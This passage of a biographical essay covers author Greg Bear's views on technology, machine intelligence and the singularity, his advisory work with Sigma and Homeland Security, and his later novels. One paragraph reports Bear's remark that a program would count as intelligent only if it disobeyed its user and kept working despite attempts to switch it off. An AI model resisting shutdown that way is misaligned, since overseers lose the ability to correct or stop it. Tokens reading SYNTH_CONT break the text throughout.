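Outside his fiction, Bear's clearest warnings were about what people would do with technology. In November 2006 a reader named Kurt, who hoped medicine would let him live indefinitely, asked on the board why Bear seemed to dislike the idea. Bear replied that only a few people, almost certainly the rich, would get the treatment, and that their money and political power would then grow for centuries. He compared each immortal to a tumour cell that takes more than its fair share of resources and harms the community around it. The tumour would spread if immortals had children who also wanted to live forever. He had made the same argument in his novel *Vitals*, and he told Means that it discouraged some readers who treasured the goal of living forever.

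Kurt objected that treatments would become cheap, as other technologies do, and another reader thought national health services might make them compulsory to save money. Bear answered that nobody knew what the treatments would cost or how often people would need them. He said nanotechnology might help, but asked "how dangerous could it be if it went wrong?" He added that if everybody got the treatment, people would need a cheap way to leave the Earth. His reply deals better with the prospect of universal treatment than with the objection that prices would fall, because his comparison with a tumour depends on the treatment staying scarce, and he gave little reason to think it would.

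In *Quantico*, Bear gave FBI agents networked glasses that recorded everything they saw, partly for evidence and partly so that agents could defend themselves against accusations. By 2010 he thought this was "pretty much coming true". He told *Lightspeed* that he had given a talk that year about a society in which nobody could get away with anything. The prospect alarmed him because he thought people need to get away with a few things, which he said "acts as a lubricant on our society".

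Brin had argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. This would not answer Bear's objection, because he disliked the thought of having one's errors "pointed out to you in endless detail", which could happen whoever was watching.

Bear considered life beyond Earth "pretty much a given", as he wrote in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* (2007), and he had lectured on the subject at a San Diego museum at seventeen. But he doubted that aliens would resemble the radiant beings of Arthur C. Clarke's fiction. When Lightspeed asked about advertising our presence, he said he strongly disapproved of sending high-powered messages into space for the time being, a view that matches his novel. He wanted a worldwide discussion first, and did not believe "small groups of nerds" should decide by themselves.

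### Could a machine think?

Bear was much more sceptical about real machines than *Queen of Angels* might suggest. "We can't create artificial intelligences," he told Means in 2004. He said that even language recognition was poor, and invited anyone who doubted it to discuss personal problems with FedEx's telephone computers. He thought creativity came from networks of flexible parts that learn and adapt, and that human engineers were far from getting such a network to run.

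Means mentioned artists who let a program do part of the creating. Bear replied that such a program was still a tool, like a paintbrush, that does what it is told. It would count as an intelligence only once it disobeyed its user and found "a way to keep on working" despite attempts to switch it off. He was giving a quick answer about computer art, not describing a danger he expected. Even so, this test is harsher than the one Jill passes when she becomes somebody by grieving.

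Two years later he used the word "intelligence" more loosely. A reader in New Zealand noticed that Goldsmith appears healthy although important parts of his mind are gone, and asked whether Bear had explored this on purpose. Bear agreed that it was a consistent theme of his, which he described as "the possibility of problem-solving intelligence without overt self-awareness". He knew as a writer that he did most of his work below the level of consciousness.

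Bear thought that social animals need something like self-awareness because they have to model their place in a group and predict how others will react to them. Without it they may lose their inhibitions, which could be one explanation among others for serial killers and corrupt politicians. Goldsmith, a man who has lost his self, is therefore a counterpart to Jill, a machine that has yet to gain one. Bear's view also helps to explain why guilt matters so much in the novel. But in the same reply he wrote that human beings are "like no machine ever designed or conceived of by any human".

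He returned to the subject in December 2010 as a guest on Robohub's *Robots Podcast* (2010). The hosts say the topics included machine self-awareness, robots as mirrors of the human condition, and how much responsibility artificial minds should have. They also say he explained how to apply Asimov's rules to robotics "if we don't want to loose control". Their summary, which is not in Bear's own words, shows that he took the loss of control seriously enough to discuss remedies, but not whether he thought Asimov's laws would work in a real machine.

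### *Blood Music* and the singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who taught at Bear's old university, San Diego State, wrote the best-known account of the technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He expected the new minds to improve themselves so fast that nobody could foresee the result. Vinge listed four ways such an intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human mind.

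Vinge cites "Blood Music" twice. He first writes that changes once expected to take a million years may happen in the next century, and adds that Bear shows major changes "happening in a matter of hours". He later lists it among four works that show how recognition of the coming "cataclysm" spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. Two of the others are Vinge's own and the third is a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, so Bear is the only American on the list besides Vinge.

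This is good evidence that Bear's story gave Vinge a vivid example, but not that it gave him the idea. Vinge's article in *Omni*, another of the four works, came out in January 1983, five months before *Analog* printed "Blood Music". The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes at length, had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. The essay also didn't need the example, since *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another version of it, omits both the sentence about Bear and the citation in the later passage.

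Bear did not share Vinge's expectations. When Means brought up the superhuman beings that Vinge imagined, Bear said people probably needed better communication with one another more than greater individual intelligence, and that he had written *Darwin's Children* with this in mind. He thought godlike minds could certainly explain humans to themselves, but asked why they would bother, since we don't spend our time telling otters why they are cute. He added that he was willing to be corrected.

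In November 2013 Bear recorded a long interview about the singularity with Danaylov at Bear's house. Danaylov (2014) took the headline of *SciFi Master Greg Bear* from Bear's description of the singularity as "the Secular Apotheosis", a way for people without a religion to become gods. They also discussed transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology, and "the brick wall of philosophy", a phrase from the programme notes.

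The novelists Ramez Naam and William Hertling joined Bear for a half-hour round table recorded the same month. According to *Greg Bear, Ramez Naam and William Hertling on the Singularity* (Danaylov, 2014), they debated whether humans and artificial minds might come into conflict, how thinking differs from computation, and whether the singularity is a religion. The notes do not record who took which side. Bear's phrase about apotheosis suggests he saw something religious in the singularity, and judging by his earlier remarks to Means, he probably thought computation fell short of thinking. His novels offer several different outcomes for humans and machines, and no forecast of whether the two will come into conflict.

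Bear died on 19 November 2022, eleven days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had imagined machines that people could instruct by talking to them, and he had also said that real intelligence would show itself in disobedience. He made both remarks before ChatGPT and the chatbots that followed it, so neither can be taken as his verdict on them.

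## What did he do as a government adviser, a franchise writer and a late novelist?

Bear began advising on public policy in the 1980s, as a member of the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy. No government body appointed the Council, despite its official-sounding name. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, two private groups wanted to influence the new administration's space policy: the American Astronautical Society and the L-5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space. The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle invited people to a weekend meeting in January 1981 at the home of Larry Niven, with whom he often wrote novels. According to Michaud (1986), in *Organizing for Politics*, Pournelle became chairman because neither of the expected chairmen could come, and he kept the position. The L-5 Society, the Vaughan Foundation and individual members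 paid for the Council's work.

About thirty people came to the first meeting, among them former astronauts, aerospace executives, Robert Heinlein and Poul Anderson, whose daughter Astrid married Bear in 1983. Neither Michaud nor *Space, The Crucial Frontier* (Gluckman, 1981), from the L-5 Society's magazine, names Bear among those present, so he probably joined later.

The Council wanted a permanently crewed base in low Earth orbit by 1990 and the ability to build one on the Moon by 2000. It asked for $30 million a year to study solar power stations in space, and for incentives to bring in private companies. One of its committees titled its report "How to Save Civilization and Make a Little Money". Two years before Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", the Council wrote that beam weapons in space might become reliable missile defences. In August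 1983, five months after Reagan's speech, it called for immediate deployment of defensive systems.

Bear described his own part modestly. In *Looking into the Future*, a 2001 interview with von Thorn, he said that the rocket scientists, generals and politicians made the major contribution. He and the other writers put their words into language that ordinary people could read, "like politicians". He felt more like a secretary than "a primary mover and shaker". But he claimed much more for the Council as a whole, which he believed had a substantial part in "Gorbachev folding his cards" and ending the Cold War.

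The evidence for that is poor. Pournelle had letters from Reagan and from the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, praising the Council's work, but Keyworth's assistant for space, Victor Reis, told Michaud that the Council's reports never reached the president and had little effect. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* reports that the historian Peter Westwick later found "no contemporary evidence" that the Council played a direct policy role in the turn to missile defence. Westwick traces SDI mainly to new technology, disputes over where to base American missiles, and moral unease about the arms race. He does think space enthusiasts helped prepare the ground by arguing for such weapons in public. Even if SDI did put pressure on the Soviet Union, that is a much smaller role than the one Bear had in mind.

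By Bear's account, the Council had more to do with private spaceflight. At one of its last meetings, in the late 1990s, NASA's administrator Dan Goldin asked members how to make things easier for private companies. "We're seeing some of the results of that work now," Bear told Lightspeed in 2010, though he did not name any decision NASA made on their advice.

### Sigma and Homeland Security

Bear also belonged to Sigma, a volunteer group of science fiction writers that Arlan Andrews, an engineer and writer, founded in 1992 while working in the White House science office. Andrews thought that government forecasters never considered disruptive technologies or events. At first he recruited only writers with doctorates, so that officials would take them seriously. In the *USA Today* article *Sci-fi writers join war on terror* (Hall, 2007), he still described a technical doctorate as a condition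 of membership. Bear, who had a bachelor's degree in English, was evidently an exception.

In May 2007 the office of Jay Cohen, undersecretary for science and technology at the US Department of Homeland Security, invited Bear and several other Sigma members to a science and technology conference in Washington. Cohen said the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had blamed them largely on a failure of imagination, and promised that his organisation would have no such failure, according to Physics Today's *Science fiction writers bring creativity to DHS* (2007).

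The writers talked with officials about keeping communications working in a disaster, detecting deep tunnels under the border, and materials that could seal off a hallway in seconds. Bear offered to introduce the department's biometrics researchers to film special-effects experts, who might help them match a face in an airport to a grainy photograph of a known terrorist. Over coffee, Bear, Andrews and the physician and novelist Sage Walker also thought up a brain-scanning skullcap for sniffer dogs that would show the handler what kind of explosive the dog had smelled.

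At a Homeland Security conference in 2008, Bear predicted that severe drought would drive many more people north from Mexico and Central America, according to ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions*. He also warned of an enemy who would press banks to call in American loans, and of someone working alone to make a biological weapon in a basement laboratory.

File 770, a news site for fans, reported that Sigma sent Andrews, Bear and the novelist and physicist Catherine Asaro to another of the department's conferences in May 2009. Bear was master of ceremonies for the week, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted in *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2009). Sigma's members received travel expenses but no fee. io9's *Your Favorite SF Author Is Making The World A Safer Place* quotes the same article as saying that the department could not point to any gadget in development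 that one of the novelists had inspired. But its deputy director of research, Rolf Dietrich, said the writers helped managers think about how people might react to a project and what unintended consequences it might have.

No proposal by Bear or Sigma is known to have been adopted. Dietrich's more modest claim is plausible, but hard to test.

The notice for Bear's *Mariposa* talk at Microsoft's research division lists Microsoft, the US Army, the CIA, Sandia National Laboratories and Homeland Security as organisations he advised, and other biographical notes add Google. Only his work for Homeland Security is well documented. Sigma members addressed meetings organised by the Army and by the Department of Energy, which owns Sandia, so the Army and Sandia may be listed because of Sigma's work. The notes give no dates or subjects for the CIA, Microsoft or Google, and each of these entries could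 refer to a single talk.

### *Quantico* and *Mariposa*

Bear told Lightspeed that it was "quite a privilege" to talk with Homeland Security people, take notes and use those notes in *Quantico* and *Mariposa*. In *Quantico*, FBI agents and a bioterrorism expert hunt a home-grown terrorist who has a plague designed to attack particular ethnic groups. The agents rub a detector they call the death stick over a surface to identify any germs there, and it shows whether they should leave.

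Bear finished *Quantico* around 2004, so the conferences of 2007 to 2009 came too late to influence it. His notes for the book must come from earlier meetings, when worried officials brought in novelists and screenwriters after the 2001 attacks. By 2008 he was also using ideas from his fiction in his advice, since the loner with a basement laboratory in his forecast is close to the villain he had already written.

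*Mariposa* (2009) brings back three of the FBI agents. Foreign debt has pushed the United States to the edge of bankruptcy, and the country looks to the Talos Corporation for rescue. Talos trains soldiers and runs security forces around the world, but it has sinister plans of its own. The debt crisis resembles Bear's warning about banks calling in loans, and he must have been thinking about the novel around the time he gave that warning.

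Bear considered both books "alarmingly spot on". He said that in *Quantico* he had predicted a major downturn caused by wars that the government had not raised taxes to pay for. A downturn did come in 2008, but it began with bad mortgages and the banks that held them, so he was mostly wrong about the cause.

### Writing in other people's worlds

Bear wrote his first tie-in novel, the Star Trek book *Corona*, in 1984, before *Blood Music* and *Eon* made him well known. He had loved the original series as a teenager. In the novel, an intelligence that arose among newly forming stars takes control of a group of scientists, and Captain Kirk has to deal with it while a new computer monitors him and can overrule his decisions.

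Bear's next franchise work was advising on the pilot of the television series *Earth 2* (1994–95), about colonists on a distant planet. As an outside writer, he had little power. He told von Thorn that when he began to act like another executive producer, the makers pointed out that they already had Steven Spielberg, and he admitted that he had "probably overstepped a bit."

Bear wrote *Foundation and Chaos* (1998), the second book of a trilogy, with the Asimov estate's permission. Gregory Benford, who arranged the project with Asimov's widow, Janet, wrote the first book, and David Brin wrote the third. Each took a different part of the story. Bear told the Science Fiction Book Club that he had helped with "the first week or so" of Asimov's *Foundation*, meaning the trial of the mathematician Hari Seldon. Asimov covers the trial in a few pages, and Bear adds what the robots were secretly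 doing at the time.

Bear had been a Star Wars fan since 1977, and he wrote *Rogue Planet* (2000) because he could not turn down the chance to show the young Anakin Skywalker, who becomes Darth Vader, starting to go bad. "I got there first," he said. In the novel, Anakin and his teacher visit Zonama Sekot, a living world that grows spaceships. Bear drew on his own novel *Legacy* and took the idea of moving a planet from his *Moving Mars*. He joked that if the films were going to rip him off, he might as well do it himself. By his count, more than fifteen later Star Wars novels used Zonama Sekot. In 2014, Lucasfilm removed nearly all the existing novels from the official Star Wars history.

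Tor Books approached Bear about the Halo trilogy, which consists of *Cryptum* (2011), *Primordium* (2012) and *Silentium* (2013). One of his children had introduced him to the games years before and became a consultant on the books. The novels tell the story of the Forerunners, who built the giant ring-shaped worlds that give the games their name. Bear worked on them with Frank O'Connor and Kevin Grace of 343 Industries, the Microsoft studio in charge of Halo.

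In 2017 he told GeekWire that the studio gave him "amazing freedom" to invent the beginnings of the Halo world, and that the fans' response was among the best any of his books had received. His freedom had limits, because the games had already fixed some events, including the betrayal by Mendicant Bias. But Bear said the designers of *Halo 4* later used his material, which suggests that the studio valued it. The Halo books seem to have given him more influence over a borrowed world than any of his other tie-in work.

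### A museum and a serial in Seattle

Bear had moved to the Seattle area in 1987. There the writer Frank Catalano introduced him to Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and GeekWire says this introduction helped bring about the Science Fiction Museum and Hall of Fame. Greg and Astrid Bear sat on its first committee, then became co-chairs with Donna Shirley, formerly of NASA's Mars programme, and worked with Allen's company Vulcan to recruit advisers and design the museum. It is now part of Seattle's Museum of Pop Culture.

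*The Mongoliad* grew out of an exercise group started by the novelist Neal Stephenson, who was passionate about swords and Western martial arts. The group met to practise Bartitsu, a Victorian system of self-defence that uses a gentleman's cane, but decided that canes were too dangerous, even with wooden tips, and changed to swords. Then they thought of writing a novel that would portray medieval sword fighting accurately. The story starts in 1241, when the Mongols have reached Legnica in what is now Poland, and follows a band of knightly monks who ride east to prevent a further invasion.

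Stephenson, Bear and their co-writers released *The Mongoliad* in instalments in 2010, through a website and an iPhone app. A subscription cost ten dollars a year. Thousands of readers contributed to a wiki about the story's world, and Bear expected a computer game to follow. The project suited Bear, who had been warning publishers about electronic books for years. In talks in 1992 he held up a Hewlett-Packard calculator, about the size of a later Kindle, as a model of what people would be reading on in ten or fifteen years. Amazon released the first Kindle in 2007. An Amazon imprint published *The Mongoliad* as three books in 2012 and 2013.

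### The last novels

*City at the End of Time* (2008) returns to the scale of *Eternity*, connecting young drifters in present-day Seattle with the last city in a dying universe, trillions of years from now. *Hull Zero Three* (2010) takes place almost entirely inside one damaged ship. Its narrator wakes cold, with almost no memory, and has to find out the ship's purpose while its other inhabitants try to kill him.

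Bear wanted this starship to be more convincing than earlier ones. A rocket has to push its unburnt fuel as well as itself, so the fuel it needs rises exponentially with the speed it must reach. In the late 1960s an astronomy professor had told him that a ship would need perhaps a billion or a trillion times its own mass in fuel to reach another star in a reasonable time. Bear therefore strapped his ship to a small icy moon in the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Solar System, and made the whole moon its fuel. The ship still needs as much fuel, but nobody has to launch it from a planet. Readers still have to take the engine on trust. *Publishers Weekly* gave the book a starred review.

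The War Dogs trilogy consists of *War Dogs* (2014), *Killing Titan* (2015) and *Take Back the Sky* (2016). Aliens known as the Gurus give humanity advanced technology, then ask for soldiers to fight the enemies who have followed them to the Solar System. The narrator is one of the marines sent to Mars. The war later reaches Saturn's moon Titan, which fascinated Bear for its orange haze, its surface rich in organic chemicals and the ocean of water underneath.

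In these books, private companies have settled Mars, and the colonists are called Muskies after Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX. Bear told GeekWire that the name honoured Musk's dreams, though not necessarily their results. He had once helped advise NASA on bringing in private companies, and there were now so many that he gave them a leading place in the story. The trilogy won neither a Hugo nor a Nebula, but it sold well enough for the publisher to plan a one-volume edition in 2017.

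That year he was also considering three young adult books set in the world of *Eon*, but he never published them. He was already working on his last novel, *The Unfinished Land* (2021), a fantasy he had been trying to work out for thirty years. In it, a boy from an English fishing village survives a battle with the Spanish Armada and drifts to a mythical land in the far north. Bear described it to the Science Fiction Book Club as a philosophical examination of "the roots of our civilization" in the form of an adventure story.

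### Death, honours and papers

Bear died in a Seattle-area hospital on 19 November 2022, aged 71. GeekWire gives the cause as complications after heart surgery, while other reports name strokes. Both accounts may describe the same events.

The following May, SFWA gave him a Kate Wilhelm Solstice Award for contributions to the science fiction and fantasy community. SFWA's *2023 Kate Wilhelm Solstice Awards* mentions his books but gives more space to his volunteer work. Besides his presidency and his part in Comic-Con, he had been SFWA's vice-president, edited its members' magazine and its 2015 Nebula anthology, and advised another museum, the Museum of Science Fiction.

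In July 2024 the library at San Diego State University, where Bear had studied and helped to teach, announced that it had acquired his archive of manuscripts and letters, along with many of his books and magazines. It acquired Vernor Vinge's archive at the same time. Culbertson (2024) wrote in *What's New-a in SCUA* that librarians had not yet processed either archive, and the library does not appear to have announced since then that Bear's is open. Researchers can already ask to see a smaller collection of his drafts, corrected proofs and letters, which SDSU Library's *American Literature* guide lists as unprocessed but available.
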